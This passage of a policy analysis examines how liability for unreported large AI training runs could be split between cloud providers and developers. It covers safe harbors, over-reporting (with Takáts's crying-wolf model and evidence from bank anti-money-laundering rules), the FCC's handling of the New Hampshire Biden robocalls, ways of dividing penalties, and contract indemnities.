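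The usage check matters most when a run grows after the customer signs. Suppose D states that it will stop at 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, but keeps going. P's count passes that total on day 29. P asks D why, gets no satisfactory answer and reports the contradiction on day 34, more than three weeks before the run reaches the threshold. If the safe harbor had required only the signed statement, P would have been protected for all 60 days and the government would have received no report.

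D may have an innocent explanation, such as having finished one model at 5 × 10^25 operations and started another, with neither run large enough to report. P could accept this if D signed a corrected statement and the network data showed a break between the two runs. But if the same group of chips had kept running without interruption, P would have to report the discrepancy. The government could then ask D for its training logs, which P would have no right to demand.

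Now suppose D rents the chips through a reseller, R. BSA pointed out that providers can't see into a reseller's systems, so they can't judge its good faith. The conditions in the bank rule would largely solve this. Under them, P could rely on R for D's signed statement and identity check if R was subject to the reporting law, answered to an American regulator and certified its checks every year. P would still do the usage check, since it operates the chips.

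If P noticed a very large run, it would tell R, and R would ask D about it. The Stored Communications Act would permit P to share its usage records with R, because R isn't part of the government. If R lied about D's answer and P had no reason to doubt R, R would be liable and P would be protected. If R didn't answer within five days, P would report the number of chips, the hours and R's name, even if P had never heard of D.

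A foreign reseller that no American agency supervised would fail the second condition. P would then have to get a statement directly from D or sell to the reseller without reliance protection. Some foreign resellers would lose business as a result, especially those that wanted to keep their customers' names from P. P could limit these losses by asking for statements only from customers with more than 5,000 chips.

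### Does a safe harbor reward paperwork?

Critics of safe harbors worry that companies will do whatever earns the protection, whether or not it prevents violations. This would be a serious problem if the safe harbor required only a signature from each customer. Suppose one in 100 large customers is hiding a run and would lie about it. Everyone signs, so P still faces a one in 100 chance that any given customer is hiding a run.

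The usage check makes much more difference than the signed statement. If P's software flags 95 percent of hidden runs and 3 percent of honest customers, the chance that a customer who passes is hiding a run is about one in 1,900. The signed statement still has some value because it forces D to estimate the size of its run and makes D easier to punish if it lied.

P could also buy good software and ignore it. Cox, the internet provider in the copyright cases, had a written policy for cutting off subscribers who repeatedly infringed copyright, as the Digital Millennium Copyright Act required for its safe harbor, but its employees routinely restored service to people they had just cut off. In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), a federal appeals court denied Cox the protection because it had not carried out its policy in any consistent or meaningful way. Courts can therefore refuse to protect a company that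 doesn't follow its written policy, but that case began in 2014, and the decision came long after the infringements.

Inspections could find such problems sooner. An inspector could feed readings from a known training run into P's monitoring system and see whether anyone at P asks about them.

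## Would liability make providers refuse or over-report lawful customers?

Even a careful provider will sometimes suspect an innocent customer, and its response depends on the consequences of each possible mistake. The government can penalize the provider for keeping a customer that turns out to be hiding a training run. If the provider turns away a lawful customer, it loses its profit on the contract but faces no penalty.

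The customer may lose far more than P does. Suppose a small drug company wants to rent $400,000 worth of chips, which would earn P $40,000, and expects to make $5 million from the research. P's software flags the company, and P would have to spend $50,000 on engineers and lawyers to settle the question. P saves $10,000 by refusing, even if it is almost certain that the company is innocent. P would treat D better, because $50,000 is a small price for keeping a $144 million contract. Refusals would therefore fall mostly on small customers, which are the least likely to be hiding a reportable run. (At $2 per chip-hour, the drug company's money buys about 0.3 percent of the computing time D used.)

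Refusing the drug company would be over-screening. P could instead keep it as a customer and report it to the government just in case, which would be over-reporting. Over-screening hurts customers, who lose their chips. Over-reporting mainly hurts officials, who must pick out the useful reports, although it also exposes lawful companies' business to the government. Reducing one problem can worsen the other. If P can protect itself by reporting anyone it suspects, it has less reason to refuse the drug company and more reason to report it.

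### Nineteen violators and 200 lawful customers

Suppose American cloud companies have 10,000 large customers in total, and 20 of them are hiding a reportable run. The companies use a test that catches 95 percent of hidden runs and mistakenly flags 2 percent of lawful customers. It would flag 19 of the 20 violators and about 200 of the 9,980 lawful customers. Only about 9 percent of the flagged customers would be violators, so if the companies closed every flagged account, they would turn away more than ten lawful customers for every violator.

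If the companies report the flagged accounts instead, the effect depends on how many reports officials can investigate. Suppose officials can investigate 50 accounts a year and choose them at random from the reports. Now suppose a higher penalty leads the companies to use a more sensitive test, which catches all 20 violators but flags 10 percent of lawful customers.

| What the companies report | Reports | Violators among them | Violators found in 50 investigations |
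|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged by the original test | 219 | 19 | 4.3 |
| Accounts flagged by the more sensitive test | 1,018 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Every large account | 10,000 | 20 | 0.1 |

The more sensitive test gives officials the name of one more violator, but they find fewer than a quarter as many.

The false alarms would probably also be spread unevenly. Monitoring software checks for signs of training, and most training is lawful. A university or start-up training a model below the threshold looks much more like D than an online retailer does, so the customers that P wrongly suspects would often be AI developers too small to owe a report.

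### How higher penalties can hide the guilty

The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, worked out how this can happen when banks report money laundering. His model has five steps:

1. A transfer may or may not be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor it.
2. If the bank monitors the transfer, it gets a signal that is either suspicious or reassuring. The signal is usually right, but not always.
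3. The bank decides whether to report the transfer. Each report costs it something.
4. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report. It decides how hard to investigate transfers that the bank reported and transfers that it didn't.
5. If the government proves that an unreported transfer was money laundering, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent transfer.

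When the signal is reassuring, the bank reports the transfer anyway if:

chance that it is laundering × chance that the government finds out × fine > cost of a report

P could be in the same position. Suppose one in ten of its customers is hiding a run, a share that is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. P's software correctly classifies 90 percent of violators and 90 percent of lawful customers. Monitoring a customer costs $20,000, and filing a report costs $10,000. The government learns the truth about 82 percent of the customers P reports and 2 percent of those it doesn't.

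A customer that P's software clears still has a 1.2 percent chance of hiding a run, and the government has a 2 percent chance of finding out. If the penalty exceeds about $41 million, the expected penalty for not reporting a cleared customer is more than the $10,000 cost of a report, so P reports everyone. The penalty must also be at least $12 million, or P would save money by not monitoring.

When P reports every customer instead of only flagged ones, the share of reported customers who are hiding runs falls from half to a tenth. The government's investigative effort in the model therefore falls in proportion, from 82 percent to about 16 percent.

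| Penalty for a missed report | What P does | Hidden runs the government uncovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neither monitors nor reports | 16 percent |
| $12 million to $41 million | Reports only flagged customers | 74 percent |
| Above $41 million | Reports everyone | 16 percent |

If a provider reports every customer, officials learn no more than if it reports none, and the provider also pays for monitoring and paperwork that help nobody.

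Penalties should therefore fall as the violation becomes more serious. If the government doubled its chance of uncovering unreported violators to 4 percent, a penalty of about $20.5 million would be enough to make P report everyone. Takáts thought Congress may have made a mistake when it raised bank fines after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because the government was also investigating more.

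He suggested that the government lower the fines, promise not to fine banks for a certain period if they have good reporting records, or charge banks a fee for each report. The fee would make unnecessary reports more expensive. If P had to pay $10,000 per report on top of its own costs, it would not start reporting everyone until the penalty reached $82 million. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is not meant to raise revenue.

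The model probably exaggerates the danger of over-reporting by cloud companies. In the model, officials learn nothing from a report except that the bank filed it. P's reports could include the customer's chip-hours, utilization and network readings, and officials could start with the most suspicious cases. In the model, nobody can later find out what the bank knew either, but an agency could use P's stored readings to check whether P's decision not to report was reasonable. If P trusts the agency to check fairly, it has less reason to report customers its software has cleared.

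### Did the banks cry wolf?

American figures from around 2000 fit the model. Takáts cites figures showing that fines and restitution for money laundering increased sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Suspicious-activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions, however, peaked in 1999 and declined afterward. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, worried that banks were filing them "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But these are national totals over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other priorities, particularly after September 2001.

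The number of suspicious-activity reports from financial institutions has kept growing, from fewer than 700,000 in 2004 to 4.7 million in fiscal year 2024 (about 12,870 a day), according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

Evidence from Italy is more detailed but mixed. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar banks that they didn't inspect. Inspected banks later filed about 18 percent more reports. Italy's financial intelligence unit rates how serious each report is, and reports with high and low ratings increased by roughly the same amount. The increase came mainly from banks that supervisors had reprimanded or otherwise acted against, while inspections that found nothing wrong had little effect.

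So pressure from supervisors increased the number of useful reports without lowering the average quality of reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which a moderate penalty also improves reporting. The finding suggests that Italian banks had not yet reached the point where more pressure makes reporting worse, and that inspecting P would be safer than raising its penalty, since inspectors can correct a provider that reports too little without frightening all the others.

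dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a gloomier conclusion about the years 2009 to 2012. Italy had just begun asking banks to judge how risky each customer was instead of applying fixed criteria, partly to reduce useless reports. Their analysis indicates that mistaken reports probably increased, while banks missed less money laundering. But they inferred the decline in missed cases from a theoretical model, because nobody can count the laundering that banks fail to notice. The study by Gara and colleagues is better evidence about enforcement, since it follows individual banks before and after an inspection.

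### Closed accounts and copyright notices

Banks also over-screen. In a 2018 report, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, estimated from a survey that 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered at high risk of money laundering, because such customers attracted more attention from regulators. The survey could not show how many of those customers were innocent.

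The Treasury Department reviewed the problem nationally in its 2023 *De-Risking Strategy* and identified three groups that often lose their accounts: companies that send money abroad for migrants, charities that work in dangerous countries, and small foreign banks. The main reason was profit, since checking these customers can cost a bank more than their accounts earn. The drug company has the same problem with P. A bank can avoid the cost by refusing a whole category of customers, and a cloud company could do the same, for example by refusing all foreign AI start-ups.

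The comparison with banks is weaker for customers like D. P has few such customers and earns millions from each. It can also measure what they do with its chips, while a charity's bank may see only that money has gone to Syria.

Copyright law shows that fear of liability can lead intermediaries to remove material that may be lawful when they lose almost nothing by removing it. Online services can lose their legal protection if they ignore a valid notice that a user has copied something illegally. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests, drawn from more than 108 million sent over six months, almost all of them to Google's search engine. About 4 percent targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work at all, and another 28 percent were of questionable validity for other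 reasons. The sample does not show how often Google complied. But the researchers also interviewed online services, and some admitted removing material when they doubted the complaint, because they feared liability.

Liability for training runs should cause fewer wrongful refusals than copyright law does, at least among the largest customers, because P would lose $14.4 million by refusing D, while a search engine loses almost nothing by removing one web page. P would also be acting on its own measurements, whereas many copyright notices come from companies that send them automatically and face little penalty for mistakes.

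### What the industry told Commerce

The trade groups that commented on Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal also predicted over-screening and over-reporting. They represent companies that would have had to pay for the checks, so their predictions call for some caution. None of the three groups discussed here estimated how many customers would leave.

Most members of i2Coalition are small or medium-sized businesses, and one member calculated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up identity checks. Commerce had assumed 20 minutes and $39 per check. i2Coalition compared Commerce's estimate with a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 per customer review. That comparison is weak, because banks have to investigate more than a customer's identity, and the survey came from a company that sells software for such reviews.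 But Commerce's figure looks too low for checking a foreign company with several layers of owners.

According to i2Coalition, providers facing large fines and vague rules would "err on the side of caution" and demand sensitive information from everyone, including Americans. It was particularly concerned about people under repressive governments who use American services to hide their identity. If a provider couldn't verify who they were, it might have to turn them away. This is a serious objection to checking every account, but a weaker one to checking only customers who rent 50,000 chips, because few dissidents rent that many.

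The U.S. Chamber of Commerce emphasized foreign competition in its filing (Voci, 2024). It warned that European governments already distrusted American access to data and might respond with rules that shut out American cloud companies. It also said Chinese providers were selling below cost in developing countries. The Chamber wanted lighter duties for smaller providers and an exemption for customers from allied countries.

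The groups objected mostly to the scope of the AI reports. i2Coalition thought the definition of a covered model might include one that only generates phone numbers to dial. A cautious provider would then have to report every foreign customer that used its services for AI. i2Coalition also said that providers have no way to monitor customers' work, which is hard to reconcile with what cloud companies told Heim and his co-authors.

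BSA was more open to know-your-customer rules, accepting that they could play an important role if they concentrated on the most capable models. It asked for a threshold such as 10^26 operations, but admitted that this threshold would cover some customers who weren't training anything and miss some powerful smaller models. It also opposed criminal penalties, arguing that they were disproportionate and would make foreign cloud companies more attractive.

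The Chamber proposed the narrowest test. A provider would report a foreign customer only if the customer used a set amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations, on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. The time limit would spare customers who slowly accumulate a large total by running a chatbot, but it would also let a developer avoid being reported by training more slowly. If the Canadian D used 25,000 chips for 120 days instead of 50,000 for 60, it would complete the same run but perform only about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in any three months.

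### Would the rule have reached many customers?

Supporters of know-your-customer rules reply that almost nobody trains models this large. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected American officials to argue that the rules would at first apply to only a handful of foreign companies, and noted that cloud companies already have some of the required information.

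A customer as large as D would also notice little difference when opening its account, since P's lawyers and credit department would check D anyway. But a credit check shows only whether D can pay, so P would still have to find out what D was doing with the chips.

The two sides were partly arguing about different duties. The "handful" of companies were those that would train the largest models, while most of the industry's complaints were about identity checks, which the same proposal would have required for every foreign account. BSA and the Chamber both asked Commerce to put the two duties in separate rules. Congress could avoid much of the opposition by separating them, because a law on unreported training runs doesn't need to make providers identify the owner of every small website.

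The American rules could do serious diplomatic harm even if they affected few customers. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Emmanuel Macron in which French AI experts warned that the rules threatened privacy and trade secrets. They suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information, while American cloud companies confirm that the developers have filed. A French developer might accept that more readily than having its cloud provider describe its training run to the American government.

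### Narrower thresholds

A high threshold protects lawful customers most effectively because it removes most of them from the test. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 large accounts have enough chips for a reportable run, and the 20 violators are among them. The same test then flags 19 violators and about four lawful customers, instead of 200. The lawful customers in this group look more like D, so the false-alarm rate might be higher, but even at 20 percent the test would flag only 36 of them. However, a developer could split its run among accounts that each stay below the threshold.

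Lawmakers also have to keep the threshold up to date. The $10,000 threshold for banks' cash reports dates from 1972, and the Treasury has never adjusted it for inflation. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, and an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports filed each year since 2014 by at least 90 percent. In the ten years to 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's main database to open only about 5.4 percent of the reports filed in that period.

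An unopened report may still be useful to investigators years later. But GAO recommended reducing the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed. A limit of 10^26 operations would become outdated in a similar way. As chips become cheaper, more ordinary companies will pass it, and a law written for a few leading developers could eventually cover hundreds of businesses.

### Reasons and appeals for refused customers

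Under the U.S. Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects a consumer's application must generally tell the applicant within 30 days and either give its reasons or explain how to get them. Congress could require the same of a cloud company that refuses or closes a large account because of the reporting law.

An existing customer could have five days to explain itself, as under the safe harbor. P would describe the pattern that caused the alarm, someone who had not made the original decision would review the customer's answer, and the chips would stay on in the meantime. This would be a small burden on officials, but without it a lawful developer might lose weeks of training because of one mistaken alarm.

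Appeals would not protect every customer, though. Copyright law lets users object when a service removes their material, but Urban and her co-authors found that users rarely do. Large cloud customers would probably appeal more often, because they have lawyers and more at stake. Appeals would help new applicants less, because P can always claim it refused them for commercial reasons. Congress could force P to accept customers, but that would be a drastic step for a reporting law.

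A simpler approach would be to end the provider's liability for a suspicious customer once it reports honestly, so that it gains nothing more by turning the customer away. An appeals process would then mainly help customers whose provider made a mistake or, if it also develops models, wanted to get rid of a rival.

### Making unnecessary reports expensive

If reports protect P, it may file too many, and a fee could discourage that. Suppose each of the 10,000 accounts is as large as D's, so that an unreported violator again costs its provider an average of $57.6 million (a one in five chance of a $288 million penalty). A flagged account has about a 9 percent chance of being used for a hidden run, so not reporting it costs P about $5 million on average. For an account that the test has cleared, the chance is only about one in 9,800, so not reporting it costs about $5,900 on average.

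A fee of $10,000 would therefore stop providers from reporting cleared accounts without discouraging them from reporting flagged ones. The government could refund it when a report was correct. But a fee that seems small to Microsoft might discourage a small provider from reporting a customer it had good reason to suspect. The right amount would also depend on the size of the contract and the accuracy of the test.

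Requiring evidence would be easier. The agency could reject reports based on suspicion unless they included the customer's chip-hours, the readings that caused the alarm and the customer's explanation. Collecting these would take P some time, which would discourage needless reports much as a fee would, and officials could use the evidence to rank the reports. A provider that sent a list of all its customers would get no protection.

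Over-reporting also depends on the standard of liability. Strict liability gives P a reason to report even customers that look innocent. Under the export rules' knowledge standard, P has no reason to report customers its checks have cleared, so a fee would add little.

In April 2026, the US Treasury's FinCEN proposed a rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs*, that would put more weight on whether a bank's program works. Treasury officials complain that current rules too often measure success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports (JD Supra, *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reads the proposal as a signal that supervisors should concentrate on significant or systemic failures instead of minor technical ones. An agency that took the same approach to P would penalize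 it for ignoring its monitoring system for months, but not for one wrong judgment about a customer whose readings were ambiguous.

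## If both failed, how should the penalty be divided?

Suppose Congress gives both companies a duty. D has to report its run, and P has to check its largest customers and report any hidden run it knows about. Neither files anything, and the government finds out a year later. Congress could have divided the consequences in four ways:

- Separate penalties: each company pays for breaking its own duty, whatever happens to the other.
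- Joint and several liability: the law sets one penalty, and the government can collect all of it from either company.
- Division by fault: a court splits one penalty between the companies according to their blame.
- Backup liability: D owes the whole penalty, and P pays only what the government can't collect from D.

### What each method does to the incentive to report

The table shows what each company would pay on average if both stay silent. It uses the earlier figures, in which D gains $50 million from secrecy, P gains $7.2 million by not reporting its customer, and the government discovers one unreported run in five. With separate penalties, D owes $300 million and P owes $40 million. The other methods impose a single penalty of $300 million. With joint and several liability, the government is equally likely to collect that penalty from either company, and with division by fault, the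 court puts 80 percent of the blame on D.

| Method | D | P | P, if D has only $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties | $60 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Joint and several liability | $30 million | $30 million | $40 million to $60 million |
| Division by fault | $48 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Backup liability | $60 million | Nothing | $40 million |

If D can pay, only separate penalties give both companies a reason to report. Under joint and several liability, D expects to pay only $30 million to keep a secret worth $50 million, because P pays the penalty half the time. Congress could deter D by raising the penalty above $500 million, but P would then expect to pay over $50 million for staying silent, which is worth only $7.2 million to it. P would watch D very closely and probably also turn away many lawful customers.

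It would help if the cloud provider had a right to recover the penalty from the developer, but Congress would have to write that right into the statute. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to create such a right for companies that had to pay damages under antitrust law.

Dividing the penalty by fault narrowly fails to deter D in this example, though a slightly larger penalty would fix that. The bigger problem is that D's share shrinks as P's blame grows. If a court put 40 percent of the blame on a careless provider, D would expect to pay only $36 million, so D would benefit from choosing a provider that never checks its meters. Dividing by fault does help investigators, because each company has a reason to produce evidence against the other.

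Under backup liability, the provider pays only if the developer can't, so it has reason to check the developer's finances rather than how the developer uses the chips. It has no reason to report a customer that can pay the penalty itself. Before renting to one that can't, it would ask for a deposit or a guarantee from the parent company. That would help the government collect the penalty, but officials still wouldn't learn about the run, and lawful start-ups without a rich parent company might not get chips.

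If D has only $100 million, it does not report the run under any of the four methods. A separate $40 million penalty is still enough to make P report a run it knows about.

Courts have been reluctant to make one company pay another's civil penalty, at least in securities law. In *Sec. & Exch. Comm'n v. Pentagon Capital Mgmt. PLC*, a 2013 fraud case, a trial judge had ordered two defendants to give up $38.4 million and pay a civil penalty of the same size, making each liable for the whole of both. An appeals court upheld joint liability for the money they had to give up but reversed it for the penalty. The D.C. Circuit (2015) overturned a similar penalty of $746,266 against a lawyer and her firm. It noted, without deciding the question, that the wording of the securities statutes suggests civil penalties should not be joint.

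This distinction makes sense, because defendants must give up the profits of a fraud only once, while a penalty is meant to punish each wrongdoer. Separate penalties can still reflect the whole scheme. In another securities case, an appeals court let a judge base the penalties for two defendants who had cooperated closely on their scheme's total gain of about $12.2 million. Congress could choose joint liability for unreported training runs, but it should say so clearly.

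### The New Hampshire robocalls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received 9,581 automated calls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice that told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid an acquaintance $150 for the recording. He also chose to display the phone number of a local Democratic organizer who knew nothing about the calls.

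Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of an affiliate, Life. Life passed the calls to phone carriers, including Lingo Telecom, which put 3,978 of the calls on the public network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) pursued Kramer and Lingo separately, for breaching different duties.

Kramer had broken the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans misleading caller information sent with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined him $6 million. The agency started with $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had checked, then doubled the total because Kramer had acted deliberately and egregiously and caused substantial harm.

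Lingo had to rate how much it knew about each call. An A rating means the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right, and a C means it has no relationship with the caller. Lingo gave all 3,978 calls an A, which made other carriers less likely to block them.

Lingo had relied on a one-page form from 2021, in which Life certified that it would identify its own customers and had verified their numbers. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) rejected this defense, finding that a carrier can't use a check-the-box agreement to shift all responsibility to its customer. It proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 verified calls.

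Kramer's fine was three times Lingo's proposed fine, even though the FCC could have sought up to $24,496 per violation from Lingo and only $14,067 from Kramer. The FCC doubled Kramer's fine because of what he had done and intended, and the rest of the difference came from how many calls it had checked in each case.

Lingo then settled for $1 million, payable in four installments. The FCC's *Order* (2024) approved the settlement as being in the public interest but did not explain why the agency had halved the fine. Lingo also accepted a three-year compliance plan, under which it can give an A only to calls from numbers it supplied itself and must check certain business customers against independent records.

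Commissioner Brendan Carr had worried that the FCC might create new obligations through its penalties and punish companies that had tried in good faith to comply. That worry is reasonable for P too, and the safe harbor would address it.

Kramer may never pay his fine. Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges* that Kramer had said he wouldn't. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), an FCC order of this kind doesn't oblige anyone to pay. To collect the fine, the Justice Department must sue within five years and win a new trial, in which the defendant can have a jury. The deadline to sue Kramer is in September 2029.

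Lingo, the careless carrier, agreed to pay $1 million, while Kramer, who planned the calls, may pay the FCC nothing. Joint and several liability would have let the FCC demand Kramer's $6 million from Lingo. The agency would have collected more money, but Lingo would have paid six times what it agreed to pay for its own mistake.

### Where the comparison with computing fails

The robocalls were illegal and aimed to keep people from voting, while D's training run is lawful. The FCC could double Kramer's fine because of the harm he caused, but an agency penalizing D would usually have no such harm to cite.

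The FCC could also base its penalty on the number of calls, but D and P each failed to file only one report, so at $1,000 per violation, each would owe $1,000. Congress could instead base the penalty on the size of the contract, as Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal did, or on the number of days the report was late. A daily penalty would give a company that had missed its deadline a reason to report before the run ended.

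The New Hampshire calls were much easier to discover than an unreported training run would be. The organizer whose number Kramer used complained to the state the next morning, and an industry group traced the calls back through the carriers. A training run has no recipients to complain about it, and cloud companies have no similar system for tracing a run across several providers.

Lingo had also made a statement that turned out to be false, claiming more than it knew when it could have given an honest rating. If P files nothing, it hasn't vouched for D. The comparison would be closer if the law required P to certify its checks. That certificate could follow the carriers' ratings, letting P truthfully give the equivalent of a B, which would state that it had verified who D was but not what D was doing.

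### Five versions of D and P

If D fooled P with a convincing lie and P met the conditions of the safe harbor, separate penalties produce the right result, because D pays $300 million and P pays nothing. Dividing the penalty by fault would probably produce the same result after a longer trial. Joint and several liability and backup liability could both make P pay for a lie it had no reasonable way to detect, so either would need an exception for providers that qualified for the safe harbor.

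In the next version, P's software flags D's run in the second week, an engineer asks about it, and a manager tells the engineer to drop the matter. P then owes its own $40 million. D should still pay its full $300 million, just as a tax evader gets no discount for having a careless accountant. If the court instead divided D's penalty by fault and put 40 percent of the blame on P, D would owe $180 million.

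An agreement to stay silent is harder to deter because P can help hide the run, for instance by splitting D's bill among several accounts. Suppose this cuts the chance of discovery to one in ten. Together, the companies gain $57.2 million from silence and expect to pay $34 million under separate penalties, so D can share its gain with P and leave both better off. To deter the agreement, Congress would have to raise their combined penalties above $572 million or give each company a reason to report the other.

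The Justice Department lets the first company to confess to price-fixing avoid criminal prosecution. If the first company to report a hidden run similarly paid nothing, the developer and the cloud provider would each have to worry that the other was about to call the agency. The offer should end when the training ends, or both companies could wait until the report was useless. Joint and several liability is also easier to justify here than in the other versions, since both companies chose the violation.

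If D and P belong to the same corporate group, P can't serve as an independent check on D. Separate penalties may also be too small to make the group report. Suppose the group puts D's run in a subsidiary with only $100 million. The group gains $50 million by not reporting, while the two companies' expected penalties total $28 million (a fifth of D's $100 million and P's $40 million). If the parent owed D's full $300 million, the expected penalties would be $68 million and the group would report.

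Congress would need to write this into the law, because American parent companies are not ordinarily liable for their subsidiaries' violations just because they own them. It could use as a model the securities law rule that makes a person who controls a violator jointly and severally liable, with a defense for good faith. In a case before the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, the Securities and Exchange Commission used this rule to argue that a man was liable for a firm's unpaid civil penalty.

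A sensible statute would treat companies under common control as one reporter. The group would owe one report and face one penalty, which the parent would have to pay if the subsidiary couldn't. If P owned only a fifth of D, the two should keep separate duties, but P's penalty would have to be larger because P would share in D's gain.

The New Hampshire case also involved two companies with shared owners, Life and Voice Broadcasting. The FCC fined neither. Voters and the League of Women Voters sued Life, Voice Broadcasting, Kramer and Lingo. Life and Voice Broadcasting settled together in the *Consent Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire.

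In the last version, D rents the chips through a foreign reseller, R, which knows that D is training a model but tells P that D is running a chatbot. Each company should answer for its own part. D didn't report, R lied, and P is at fault only if it skipped its checks or ignored the results. But the government may be unable to collect anything from R.

Some backup liability is easiest to justify here, because P chose to do business with R and could have asked for financial security first. P could be liable for R's unpaid penalty, but not for D's. If R's penalty was also $40 million, P might require R to buy a bond for that amount, which is a financial company's promise to pay if R doesn't. At an assumed price of 2 percent a year, the bond would cost R $800,000 a year. R could afford that on a $144 million contract, but requiring a bond might drive away smaller resellers, so the rule should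 apply only to very large rentals.

The Lingo settlement takes a gentler approach to companies in the middle. Before carrying calls for another phone company, Lingo must confirm that the company's contracts prohibit unlawful traffic and that the company has answered requests to trace calls over the past year. P could make similar checks on R, though a term in R's contracts wouldn't show that R enforces it.

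### How contracts move the cost

Whatever the statute says, D and P can use their contract to change who finally pays.

A warranty is a promise that a fact is true. D might warrant that it will stay below the threshold or report the run, and P could sue for its losses if D did neither. P might also have a stronger defense against the government if the warranty made it reasonable for P to believe D. After Lingo, though, P shouldn't expect a standard form to replace its own checks.

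Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement has long included an indemnity, a promise by customers to cover Amazon's losses from outside claims about their use of the service or their violations of the law. If the government penalized P over D's run, P would argue that the penalty was such a claim. D would answer that the penalty was for P's failure to report, not for D's use of the chips.

Google Cloud's standard terms have been narrower. They cover customer-approved settlements and court-awarded damages and costs, so a civil penalty from an agency might not qualify. A customer as large as D would negotiate its own terms anyway and might refuse any indemnity, while a small developer would have to accept whatever the provider offered. An indemnity also wouldn't protect the provider if the developer couldn't pay.

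Termination rights let P stop serving D. Amazon's standard terms allow it to suspend a customer immediately if the customer's activity could expose Amazon to liability. P could add a right to switch off D's chips unless D produced a receipt for its report. The threat would worry D, which might lose weeks of training, but P would hesitate to carry it out because ending the contract on day 30 would cost P $72 million in rent.

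A powerful developer could also use the contract to keep its provider quiet. It might demand strict confidentiality, or the right to leave without paying if the provider ever reported it. Congress should make such clauses unenforceable against a provider that reports in good faith.

### Can P pass a penalty on to D?

American courts often refuse to enforce an indemnity for deliberate wrongdoing, but they are more willing to enforce one if the company was careless or was liable without fault. The result can depend on the state and on the statute behind the penalty.

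Congress has sometimes specified whether one party may cover another's liability. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a company may not pay an employee's fine for bribing a foreign official. The Superfund law on toxic waste lets companies agree among themselves who will pay for a cleanup, but the government can still collect from any liable company. When the SEC settles a case, it commonly makes the defendant promise not to seek reimbursement for the penalty, even from an insurer.

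An indemnity could undermine a system of separate penalties. If D reimburses P's whole $40 million penalty, P still gains $7.2 million by staying silent and loses nothing, so it doesn't report. D's average penalty rises from $60 million to $68 million, but the government loses its second source of information. P has to bear at least $36 million itself to have a reason to report, so D could reimburse no more than a tenth of P's penalty.

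Under joint and several liability, an indemnity that lets P recover everything from D means that D again expects to pay $60 million. This gives D a reason to report but removes P's.

Congress should therefore forbid P from recovering a penalty for its own failure to check or report. It could still let P charge D for the cost of investigating a false answer, since that would encourage P to ask questions.

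P might respond by charging D an extra $8 million in advance, the average cost of staying silent. This is much less harmful than an indemnity, because P keeps the $8 million whether or not it reports D and so still saves money by reporting. Insurance is closer to an indemnity, because the insurer pays only after P is caught. However, an insurer might insist on seeing P's monitoring system before selling it a policy.
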